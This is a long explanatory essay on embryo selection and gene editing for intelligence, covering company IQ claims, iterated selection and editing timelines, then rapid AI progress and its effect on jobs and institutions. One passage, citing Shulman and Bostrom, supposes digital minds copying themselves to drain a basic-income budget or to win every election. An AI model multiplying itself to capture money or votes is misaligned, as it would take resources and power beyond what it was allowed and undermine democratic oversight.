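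Herasight says in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* that customers cannot easily tell whether a score means anything unless firms validate it and are open about their methods. But the company would not disclose exactly how it built its intelligence score, which it considers a trade secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild the score to check its accuracy. One of the three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper because Herasight withheld these details. Herasight did repeat the tests with a score built from public data. Those results support its conclusions about families in general, but they do not show how well its own product performs.

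In the sibling data, a sibling one standard deviation higher on the score also had, on average, 0.15 standard deviations more education, about 0.16 more occupational status and 0.10 more family income. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations (1.54 × 0.71). On these figures, that would move an otherwise median child to about the 57th percentile for education and the 55th for income. Herasight found no significant effect on general happiness.

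### The 14-point claim

In November 2026, news outlets reported that another company, Nucleus Genomics, could add 14 points to a child's IQ. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, had written that its new model could "optimise" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 points, according to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026), whose headline says the company's AI picks the child with 14 more points.

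Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a technical paper that Nucleus published in September. The paper gives an expected difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Only parents who would otherwise have implanted the lowest-scoring embryo could expect to gain that much. The expected gain over an average embryo is about 7.2 points, according to the paper.

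The formula gives nearly the same result. Nucleus says its model explains about 19% of the variation in its tests on siblings. At 19%, the best of ten embryos is expected to be 7.1 points above average and the worst 7.1 points below, a difference of 14.2. For five embryos, the difference is 10.8 points, which matches the company's figure, and the best is expected to be 5.4 points above average. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, cites an outside analysis that put the advantage over an average embryo closer to 5 points.

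According to InfoVaticana, the computational biologist Lior Pachter objects that the company's calculation wrongly assumes people do not choose partners with mental abilities similar to their own. When clever people tend to have children with each other, families differ more from one another, and siblings differ less than the formula assumes. If partners' genetic scores correlated at 0.2, for instance, the 0.71 would fall to about 0.63, and the gain from ten embryos would fall only from 7.2 points to 6.4.

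The National Advertising Division, through which American advertisers regulate themselves, decided in September that Nucleus's marketing had overstated how accurately the company could predict IQ and other traits, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal. Radar Digital adds that the evidence did not show the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult.

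That finding is compatible with an average gain of 7 points. With a score that predicts 19% of the variance, the higher-scoring of two siblings would be the cleverer one about 64% of the time. Choosing by that score would raise average intelligence across many families, but a company that promised to find the cleverest embryo would often be wrong.

### Scores that partly measure families

Part of a score's predictive power may come from the home that parents provide, which doesn't help in choosing among their embryos. That part is large for education. Emily Merchant writes in a UC Davis article that the most recent score for educational attainment accounts for about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. With ten embryos, using the first figure in the formula gives an expected benefit about 70% larger than using the second. Lin and colleagues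 also found, in a study of twins, that a good deal of the predictive power of scores for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families.

Herasight left out data on educational attainment for this reason, and its intelligence score was only about 12% weaker when used to compare siblings. The disagreement with Lin and colleagues may come from differences in the scores or in the people tested. Either way, using figures from siblings in the formula solves the problem. The Herasight and Nucleus estimates both do this, so critics cannot dismiss the whole predicted gain as an effect of family background.

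### Ancestry and unwanted traits

Most genome-wide studies have used people of European descent, as Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* points out. The DNA letters in a genetic score are often only markers that lie near the letters that affect the trait. In another population, the two may be inherited together less often, in which case the marker predicts less.

Merchant says the education score explains almost none of the variance among people of colour. Herasight found a smaller loss for its intelligence score in American children. The score kept about 89% of its strength in Hispanic children, 66% in African Americans and 59% in East Asians. The East Asian figure is based on only 136 children, so the true figure could be very different. If the same losses applied between siblings, a 7.1-point gain for a European family would become about 4.7 points for an African American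 one. Larger studies in other populations should narrow the difference.

Choosing embryos by a score for intelligence might also select for traits parents do not want. Earlier studies had linked genetic variants associated with higher intelligence to autism and anorexia. Herasight looked at 20 psychological traits in the American children. Those with higher scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD and fewer psychotic-like experiences, and they were no more likely to have autistic traits. Among British siblings, those with higher scores also tended to have less heart disease and related illness, though only the result for high blood pressure was statistically convincing.

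This is reassuring, and it fits the earlier evidence that higher intelligence has few drawbacks in people. But the psychological comparison used children from different families, so better-off homes could explain some of the benefits. The children were also only nine or ten, too young for many mental illnesses to have appeared. Herasight found no significant link with Alzheimer's disease, but its sibling data included only 461 cases, and most of the people were still too young for the disease.

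Choosing for several traits at once would be one way to avoid unwanted effects, but it would reduce the gain in intelligence. Medical Xpress notes that the embryo that ranks highest for IQ may rank lowest for height. If parents gave equal weight to IQ and one unrelated trait, they could expect, in each trait, about 71% of the gain they would get by choosing for it alone, so a gain of 7.1 IQ points would become 5.

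### Few embryos and many losses

Gwern estimates that the median patient has about five embryos to choose from, not ten, and some of those do not survive freezing, fail to implant or miscarry. If the genetic predictor explains 19% of the variance in intelligence, the best of five embryos is expected to be 5.4 IQ points above the couple's average, the second-best 2.3 points above, and the third exactly average, so a couple whose two best embryos fail can expect no gain.

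Gwern modelled these losses with records from two groups of IVF patients and the scores available in 2016. The gain fell from about 3 points in the ideal case to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. Scores have improved since then. If the expected gain in the ideal case is now about 7 points, the same losses would leave about 1 to 1.6 points.

Supporters can reply that most of these patients were having trouble conceiving, and that many were probably in their late thirties or older. A fertile woman of 25 would usually produce more usable eggs, and she could freeze several batches before making any embryos. Selection may therefore add only a point or two for people who already need IVF, while couples who went through IVF just to select an embryo could get closer to the figures in the table. But they would be undergoing a tiring and sometimes risky procedure that they did not otherwise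 need.

### What doctors would like to see first

Professional societies have warned that polygenic screening is not ready for clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that doctors still lacked enough evidence that the screening was safe and effective, and that choosing for traits such as intelligence lay outside reproductive medicine. *Foretelling the Future* says that most of the data come from modelling rather than treatment results. An opinion article in Live Science (2026) objects that nobody has agreed how accurate a score should be before clinics use it on embryos.

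Grown siblings are good but imperfect stand-ins for embryos. Laboratories read an embryo's DNA from only a few cells, so they can make more mistakes than with a blood sample. UK Biobank volunteers also grew up decades ago, and the genes that helped them do well at school may matter more or less in the 2040s.

A trial could settle most of the question of how much choosing among embryos adds to IQ. Clinics would randomly assign couples to receive either their highest-scoring embryo or one picked by lot. Each group would need only about 70 children to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point gain. But if the first children were born in 2027 and tested at age 11, the results would come in 2038, and companies would be selling different embryo scores by then.

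### Whether one round could upset anything

About 2% of American babies now come from IVF, according to Komando. If all their parents chose the best of ten embryos, if this added the full 7.1 IQ points, and if the parents were otherwise like other parents, their children would make up about 5% of people born in the same year with IQs above 130 and about 6% of those above 145, a change too small for teachers to notice.

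Gwern doubts that IVF could ever account for more than about 10% of American births. At that level, selected children would make up more than a fifth of children with IQs above 130 and more than a quarter of those above 145. Other parents might well resent this, especially at selective schools and universities. But the selected children would all be within the range of ability that teachers and employers already know, and most top students would still come from families that had not selected embryos. The differences in education and income that Herasight found between siblings suggest that the advantage would be even smaller in adult life. Gwern calls this kind of selection "more or less trivial in consequences".

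If every couple chose among embryos, the average IQ would rise by 7 points, about twice the estimated national gain from iodised salt. Nearly 6% of the population would exceed 130 on the original scale, instead of 2.3%. Universities would have to add places or raise their admission standards.

Sparrow's enhanced rat race requires the gain to keep growing. The score published in 2018, which predicts 5% of the variance, would have given 3.7 points with ten embryos. By 2026 the gain was 5.8 points using Herasight's uncorrected results, or 7.1 using Nucleus's. It therefore grew by 0.3 to 0.4 points a year, close to the slow case in the earlier model, in which parents and children barely notice the difference.

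The pace couldn't speed up for long either. Choosing among ten embryos with a score that predicted half the variance would add 11.5 points. If the gain rose by 2 points a year from its present level, as in the fast case, it would reach 11.5 points in a little over two years. One choice among ten embryos would fall far short of the 50-point difference between a manager and a new recruit that made the fast case so disruptive. Clinics would need hundreds of embryos from each couple to approach 20 points, and to go much further they would have to select repeatedly or change the DNA.

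## How much gene editing and repeated selection could add, and how soon

Iterated embryo selection would repeat the choice among embryos several times before any child was born. Scientists would read the DNA of embryos from several couples and take stem cells from the highest-scoring ones. They would turn those cells into eggs and sperm, then combine them to make a second set of embryos. Genetically, these would be the couples' grandchildren, although their parents had never been born. The scientists could repeat the selection as often as they liked, then implant an embryo in the ordinary way.

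According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, Carl Shulman first described the technique in its present form in 2009. He and Bostrom later suggested that the eggs and sperm might mature in six months or less, so ten rounds of selection would take about five years rather than 250.

### Why the rounds do not simply add up

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing among ten embryos would add less than 65 IQ points, and ten rounds less than 130. These limits are a little higher than their single-round gain of 11.5 points multiplied by the number of rounds, and they expected diminishing returns to keep the real gains lower. With the weaker genetic scores available in 2026, the first round would add about 7 points, so five rounds would add about 35 if each added as much as the first.

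The gains would shrink because selection uses up the variation it depends on. Suppose half the copies in the starting embryos have the helpful letter at every DNA position that affects intelligence. The variance among new embryos is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of helpful letters. By the time selection has raised *p* from 50% to 90%, the standard deviation among embryos has fallen to 60% of its original value. A round that once added 7 points would then add about 4.

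Starting with more people would provide more genetic variation, but the child would be less closely related to each of them. Four rounds could combine the DNA of 16 people, each contributing about a sixteenth, as a great-great-grandparent does. A woman who wanted a child more closely related to her genetically could have her own egg fertilised with sperm from the selected line, but the child would inherit only about half the gain. Breeding from a single couple would mean crossing brothers with sisters, which brings harmful recessive variants together.

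Polygenic scores would also predict intelligence less accurately after several rounds of selection. Chromosomes swap pieces each time an egg or sperm forms, so more of the markers in a score would be separated from the DNA letters that affect intelligence. Researchers estimate each marker's weight from living people, and nobody knows whether those weights would hold for a genome with far more helpful letters than anyone has ever had.

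Plant breeding gives some reason for optimism about repeated selection. Breeders in Illinois began selecting maize for high oil content in 1896 and eventually raised it far above that of any plant in the original crop. But they grew and measured every generation. Iterated embryo selection would skip this, so if choosing embryos by their genetic scores also favored something harmful, people might not find out until a child grew up.

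### Eggs and sperm from the laboratory

Nobody has yet made a mature human egg or sperm from the kind of stem cell this technique needs, but in 2016 the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy, fertile pups.

The Californian company Conception is trying to make human eggs from stem cells. It turns blood cells into stem cells and grows them into "mini-ovaries", small balls of tissue containing future eggs and their supporting cells. In *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), Conception announced that its mini-ovaries had produced primary oocytes, which are early egg cells. The oocytes had entered meiosis, the cell division that leaves an egg with one set of chromosomes instead of two, but the company had not grown them to maturity.

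Research on making sperm from stem cells is at a similar stage. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* describes how a team at the University of Pennsylvania combined reprogrammed human cells with cells from mouse testes and transplanted them into live mice. Some of the human cells began meiosis, but none became mature sperm.

The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah company says it has grown human sperm in a lab* (2026) reports that Paterna Biosciences had used its sperm to fertilise eggs. This method would not help much with repeated selection, which requires making sperm or eggs from embryos. The Niche's *Have we reached the reproductive frontier of lab-grown sperm?* notes that the company reportedly started with sperm stem cells, which come from testicular tissue, and a five-day-old embryo has no such tissue.

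The other result came from Oregon Health & Science University in 2025. Geo News' *Human skin cells turned into fertilisable eggs for first time* reports that scientists replaced a donor egg's nucleus with one from a skin cell, then made the egg discard half its chromosomes. They produced 82 eggs this way. After fertilisation, fewer than 9% reached the stage at which a clinic would implant them, and all the embryos had abnormal chromosomes, according to Particle.news' *Scientists Create Fertilisable Human Eggs From Skin-Cell DNA in Lab*. Each attempt also needs a donor egg. In Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells*, Hayashi called the method "too inefficient and high risk" for clinics at present.

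Scientists might be able to avoid making embryos in every round of selection. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded a non-profit that promotes human genetic engineering, discusses this idea in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). Researchers would make cells go through meiosis in a dish, choose those with the best half-genomes, join them in pairs and repeat. He thinks this could cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months, once somebody works out how to do it.

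Benson-Tilsen considers the DNA the easier part. Cells also carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and eggs and sperm need a particular pattern of marks. A cell with excellent DNA but the wrong marks might not develop into a healthy baby. He calls this problem the main bottleneck, and nobody has solved it.

### A hundred edits at once

Editing could produce a chosen combination of DNA letters without waiting for an embryo to have it by chance. Suppose an embryo has the less helpful letter at 100 positions, and changing each one is expected to add 0.2 IQ points. If the effects add up, the child would gain 20 points if all 100 letters affect intelligence, but only 10 if half of them do.

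Not knowing which DNA letters affect a trait is a bigger problem for editing than for selection. A genetic marker is good enough for ranking embryos if it is usually inherited with a letter that affects the trait, but changing the marker itself does nothing. Geneticists would have to find the letters that do affect the trait, and for most traits they know very few.

The assumed 0.2 points per edit is plausible. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, say that a single variant usually shifts a trait by less than about 1% of its standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points. Editing both copies could therefore add as much as 0.3 points, though the hundredth-best variant would probably add less than the best.

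Visscher, Savulescu and their co-authors calculated how much gene editing could reduce the risk of common diseases. They took the variants most strongly linked to each disease and assumed that these cause it. Ten edits would cut a person's lifetime risk of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%, and of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%. The risk of major depression would fall only from 15% to 9%.

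Intelligence is probably more like depression than like heart disease or diabetes. The large effects for those two diseases depended on uncommon variants that give strong protection, and nobody has found comparable variants for intelligence. The fall in depression amounts to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations in underlying risk, which for intelligence would be between four and five IQ points.

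Visscher and colleagues also give several reasons why the real effects would be smaller than predicted. Early studies tend to exaggerate effects, and a variant that helps people today may help less in future environments. These losses multiply. If half the 100 edits do nothing, the studies overstated the rest by 10%, and their effect in the child's lifetime is only 75% of what it was in the people studied, the 20 points become less than 7, about the gain from selecting once among ten embryos.

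A better understanding of the brain could improve these figures. In sickle cell disease, doctors have greatly increased a useful form of haemoglobin by disrupting one regulator gene, even though the common variant near that gene has a much smaller effect. If similar genes regulate the brain, a few edits might achieve as much as hundreds would otherwise. But to find those genes, scientists would have to understand the mechanisms behind intelligence, and they don't yet.

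*Nature* published the calculations alongside an objection, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), which argues that the technology involves considerable risk and uncertain benefits. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, was harsher and headed its response in *Briefly Noted* "Eugenics in Nature". Visscher and colleagues accept much of the scientific criticism and say that nobody can do editing on this scale yet. They predict that editing tens or hundreds of variants could be technically possible in about 30 years, and argue that people should discuss the consequences before then.

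Many genetic variants affect several traits. Higher intelligence seems to have few drawbacks in living people, but editing could create combinations of variants that hardly anyone has ever carried. By Visscher's figures, only one person in two billion would have all ten protective variants for Alzheimer's disease by chance. Researchers might find no living person to study who has a given combination of 100 variants. Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for a very large change might not survive.

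### Wrong cuts and mixed embryos

The best-known editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts both strands, and the cell repairs the break. The tool can cut in the wrong place, or the cell can delete DNA letters during the repair. Sometimes the cell loses a whole chromosome. Newer tools called base editors and prime editors rewrite letters without cutting both strands. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a study of prime editing in ordinary body cells in which fewer than one edit in 500 caused an unintended insertion or deletion.

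That rate of unintended changes is low for treating a disease with one edit, but if it applied to each of 100 edits, about 18% of cells would have at least one. Missed edits would matter less, since an embryo that received only 95 of the 100 would still get most of the benefit.

Editing can also leave an embryo with a mixture of cells, some edited correctly, some wrongly and some not at all, which biologists call mosaicism. Clinics can safely test only a few cells from each embryo. If 10% of an embryo's cells carried a harmful change and the clinic tested five at random, it would miss the change 59% of the time.

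He Jiankui's experiment had several of these faults. He tried to copy a natural mutation that protects people from HIV, a 32-letter deletion in the gene *CCR5*. Neither of the twins born in 2018 had that deletion. They had other changes to the gene, one girl still had a normal copy, and outside scientists who examined his data saw signs of mosaicism. A third edited child was born later. The experiment showed that edited embryos can become living children, but it did not produce the one change he wanted, let alone a hundred.

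Gene-editing tools have improved since. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported using base editing on two genes in human embryos. The Center for Genetics and Society says the edits worked with relatively high efficiency. According to its later article, *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*, the embryos avoided the widespread chromosome damage seen with earlier tools, but some still had edits in the wrong place and mixtures of genetically different cells. Nucleus Genomics, the company behind the 14-point claim, plans to fund the next phase.

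Laboratory-made eggs and sperm could solve much of the testing problem. Scientists could edit a stem cell, let it multiply into a colony of nearly identical cells, and read the whole genome of some of them. They would then make eggs or sperm only from a colony in which they found no mistakes. They could also make the 100 edits in batches and check the cells after each batch. Long growth in the laboratory can introduce new mutations, though. Progress on laboratory-made eggs and sperm is therefore important for editing as well as for repeated selection.

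### The companies

Three American start-ups that planned to edit embryos attracted attention in 2025, and two soon closed. Manhattan Genomics lasted about four months before its founders fell out, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. Bootstrap Bio, the only one that openly advertised raising intelligence, ran out of money. Preventive raised $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI, and says it wants to find out whether editing can safely prevent serious disease. It did not respond when WIRED asked about its status in April 2026.

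Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. By September it was testing ways to repair disease genes in cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). None of these companies has announced a pregnancy.

Embryo-editing companies would have very few customers if they only prevented inherited disease, because most couples at risk can already use testing to choose a healthy embryo. Undark cites an estimate that, for 19 single-gene disorders, fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples who could not do this. The biologist Max Berry drew a commercial conclusion at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, where one of his slides said that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". Companies that begin with disease may therefore come under pressure to edit for other traits. But at present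 they are working on one gene at a time, which would add almost nothing to intelligence.

### Editing an adult brain

Gene therapy for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and older people could use it to keep up with the young. Doctors already edit some cells in living patients. Recently, a team in Philadelphia corrected a single DNA letter in the liver cells of a baby with a dangerous metabolic disorder.

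The brain is harder to reach. Editing tools usually travel inside a modified virus or a tiny particle of fat, and the lining of the brain's blood vessels keeps most of them out. Those that got through would have to enter a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion nerve cells. High doses of virus can also provoke the immune system. In 2022 a 27-year-old man with muscular dystrophy died from an immune reaction to the virus that carried his gene therapy.

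Many genetic variants linked to intelligence probably act while the brain is forming. Most of that development is finished by adulthood, and editing the variants at 40 would not redo it. If the edits reached 30% of the relevant cells, and half of the variants still had any effect in adults, a set of edits that would add 20 IQ points in an embryo might add about 3 in an adult.

Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful. His "optimistic ceiling" for adult editing is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. He gives no detailed calculation, and accepts that delivery is difficult and that the tools damage DNA. Bootstrap Bio's founders began with adult editing and then switched to reproductive cells, according to *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (Alexander and Swetlitz, 2025). Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, favors editing embryos to prevent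 disease because treating a sick adult "usually cannot reverse the damage that has already occurred", as quoted in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026).

### Benson-Tilsen's comparison

Benson-Tilsen compared these methods with most of the others that people have proposed. He wants to create many people seven standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 205, because he thinks people as they are now cannot make advanced AI safe. He warns that he made up the numbers in his summary table, so they are best read as one enthusiast's guesses.

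His ranking of methods is still informative. He dismisses drugs and most brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce", which fits the evidence from trials. He thinks linking distant brain areas with electrodes might do more, but would probably need over a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more nerve cells than they record. Nobody knows enough about slow processes in nerve cells to simulate a whole brain on a computer. He concludes that changing the genome before birth "is the way that will work".

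He calculates the possible gain from that route. A polygenic score that predicts about 12% of the variance in IQ has a correlation of roughly one third with IQ. If scientists could build a genome ten standard deviations above average on the score, the child's expected IQ would therefore be about 3.3 standard deviations above average, a gain of 50 points.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a relationship found in ordinary people would hold for a genome unlike any that has existed. Fewer than one person in 10²² would reach such a score by chance. Some of the 12% may also reflect the homes that parents provide, which gene editing could not reproduce. A gain of 50 points is therefore possible on present evidence, but nobody can say how likely it is.

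### Twenty years to an adult

Experts disagree widely about when edited children could be born. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that, with enough money, somebody could probably do it abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that editing was three to five years from being ready for patients. Three professional societies wrote in May 2025 that research to understand the risks fully would "take much more than a decade". These forecasts are about editing embryos safely for any purpose, and only Visscher's forecast of 30 years is about changing many variants at once. The table includes a year for pregnancy and clinical work.

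| Stage reached | Technique ready | First births | First children turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing for disease, on Amato's forecast | 2028 to 2030 | 2029 to 2031 | 2049 to 2051 |
| Editing with the risks fully understood, on the societies' forecast | Well after 2035 | Well after 2036 | Well after 2056 |
| Editing tens or hundreds of variants, on Visscher's forecast | About 2055 | About 2056 | About 2076 |

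Repeated selection could arrive sooner than what the last row describes, because nobody has to identify the exact DNA letters that matter. If Conception or a rival made usable eggs by 2032, and researchers then needed eight years to develop several safe rounds of selection, the first children might be born around 2041 and turn 20 around 2061. Both dates are guesses. Faster research, including research by AI, could bring the first births forward but would not shorten the 20 years the children need to grow up.

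The first groups would be small but could still be important. If 1% of newborns gained 30 IQ points, the average for the whole population would rise by only 0.3 points. Yet that 1% would include more than half of the people born that year with IQs above 145 on the original scale, and nearly nine in ten of those above 160. Ordinary schools might change little, but the most selective universities and research institutes could change almost completely within a few years of the first group's arrival.

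The pace of later improvement would depend on how long clinics waited for evidence. If they added a 7-point round of selection every three and a half years, the gain would rise by 2 points a year, as in the fast version of Sparrow's rat race, until the variation ran low. If they waited 20 years to see how each group of children turned out before adding another round, the gain would rise by about 0.35 points a year, and parents would barely notice the difference.

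## Whether machines will upset the order before enhanced people can

A child conceived in December 2026 will turn 18 in about September 2045. If her parents choose the best of ten embryos, she may score about seven IQ points higher than their average child would. If she goes into research, she will probably finish her doctorate in the 2050s. AI developers work much faster. Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and by April 2026 it was Claude Mythos Preview.

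According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Claude models could complete four-minute software tasks in March 2024, 90-minute tasks a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that. If the four-month pace holds, the longest tasks they can complete will be about a week and a half of full-time work when the child is conceived, seven weeks when she is born, and a year by her first birthday.

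The trend can't continue until she grows up, because by 2045 the tasks would take a person longer than the age of the universe. But if the trend lasted only a few more years, machines would be far ahead of her, and so far it has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows a similar speedup on a broader index of abilities. The best score on that index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came in April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason in steps. Better training methods probably caused it, since AI did little of the research at the time.

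### AI research and mathematics in late 2026

AI now does much more of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how much of this work AI performs. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figure deserves some caution. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

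An outside team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

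In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the typical estimate had been higher, at about four times as much output with AI as without it. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for computers to run the experiments.

People still choose most of the problems. In one experiment, Anthropic asked Claude agents to work out how a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the question and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. However, people had picked the question and decided how to score the answers, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

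Mathematics has changed even faster. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in October 2026, and 63% of them were complete solutions. The model tried about 4,000 problems and failed on most, but each result took only about three hours of ordinary computing. Even if every failure took as long, the whole project would have used about 12,000 hours, about as many as one person works in six or seven years.

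djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude in November. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would solve the problem together in around 2050, when the child conceived now would be about 22.

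Rapid discovery does not always change much outside the field. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's results, but he expects that some of the ideas would lead to useful things once mathematicians understood them. There is a similar lag in computer security, where the number of known software flaws has grown much faster than the number that attackers are known to exploit, according to METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). Judging the effect on the social order therefore requires looking at jobs and schools as well as at what AI can do.

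### Minds that arrive fully educated

Machines could upset the social order even if they were no cleverer than people, because their owners can copy them along with everything they have learned. A hospital that needs another radiologist has to find someone who has spent about 30 years growing up and training. Developers who improve an AI model can update every copy at once, whereas each new class of medical students has to start from the beginning.

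Copies of an intelligent machine have no childhood, so parents and schools play no part in producing them. A copy made today has the same abilities as one made last month, so seniority doesn't matter among them. They need no pensions, because a company can switch to a newer model.

Sparrow worried that people's abilities would fall behind those of later cohorts. AI creates a similar problem, except that a better model can surpass younger and older people at the same time. Employers can replace an old model with a new one, but they have no comparable way to improve their employees' abilities.

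Copying a model also copies its errors. An accountant who misunderstands a tax rule harms a few dozen clients, but a widely used model that gets the rule wrong could put the same error in millions of tax returns.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the consequences in most detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagined that engineers would scan human brains and run them as software, producing workers he called "ems". Employers would train one excellent em and make as many copies as they could use. He expected most ems to descend from a few hundred unusually productive people. He thought even these ems would go out of date, because minds become less flexible with experience, and that employers would replace them with copies trained in newer methods.

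Competition would push the wages of ems down to roughly the cost of running them. Suppose an em can do an accountant's work on hardware that costs $2 an hour. As long as firms can buy more hardware, no accountant can charge much more than $2 for the same work, and people cannot live on that. Hanson expected humans to live off property and investments instead, which would not help people who had none.

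Hanson assumed that brain scanning would come first, but developers have built capable machines by training them on huge amounts of text and other data. His predictions about families of brain emulations descended from particular people therefore have little bearing on today's AI. The argument about wages depends only on cheap copying, so it still applies, except to jobs that customers want a person to do, such as looking after a toddler.

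### Copies, incomes and votes

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if some machine minds had interests that mattered morally. Human populations take decades to double, but a population of digital minds could grow as fast as people built computers to run it. Such growth would cause trouble for any institution that gives something to each individual.

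If a government paid every mind a basic income of $10,000 a year, for example, and a digital mind cost $1,000 a year to run, each new copy would bring in $9,000 a year more than it cost. Digital minds that wanted this income, or anyone who could control it, would keep making copies until the budget ran out. The government would have to limit copying or stop paying every mind the same amount.

Elections would face the same problem. In a city with a million voters, a digital mind with the right to vote could make a million and one copies of itself and win every election. The law could require copies to share a single vote, but after a few years of separate experience they might disagree with one another and reasonably want separate votes. Democracies have never needed a rule for copied voters because humans cannot create large numbers of new adults quickly.

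These problems are further off than the effect on wages. No country lets AI systems vote, and the money they earn goes to their owners. Nobody knows whether present systems have interests of their own. Employers can replace staff with copies of a system whether or not it has interests, but the argument about votes applies only if governments make machines citizens.

### Young mathematicians

For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed some of the people most exposed to these changes, 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Asked whether the chance of staying in academic mathematics had risen or fallen over the last couple of months, about 70% said it had fallen and 9% said it had risen, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.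 Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October release, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after that release.

Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) gives more of the results. About 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a job that could lead to tenure, and 81% had considered changing their plans because of it, though only 8% had decided to. Some had become wary of discussing unfinished work. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the respondent's group was still studying and came back with an AI-generated proof.

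More than half of the respondents who had used AI in their research disliked using it. Even so, about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, and DeepTech says that many feared falling behind in the race to publish. Sparrow predicted similar pressure on parents, who might enhance their children only because other parents were doing it.

The survey probably overstates how discouraged the profession is as a whole. The three MIT students who ran it had planned to question only their own department, so they could write to it about the problems AI was causing. People who were already worried may have been more likely to reply. The main question also measured the direction of a change, not its size, so someone whose chance of staying had slipped from 90% to 85% counted towards the 70%. The answers are good evidence that many young mathematicians are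 discouraged, but it will take several years of hiring and enrolment records to show how many leave.

Romero sees the survey as a warning for every other profession, but mathematics may be unusual because it suits training on answers that a computer can check. Mathematicians also get much of their standing from being the first to prove something, so being outdone by a machine would damage their standing more than it would a dentist's.

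Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, of MIT's mathematics department, expect the mathematics profession to adapt. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), they argue that published papers can no longer be decisive evidence of ability when a model can produce a decent result within an hour. They want universities to rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations. Mathematicians would spend more of their time interpreting machine results and explaining them to others.

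There is plenty of that work to do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines of code. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it all. The proposal gives mathematicians a purpose, but universities would still have to decide how many people to pay to do the work.

### Entry-level jobs

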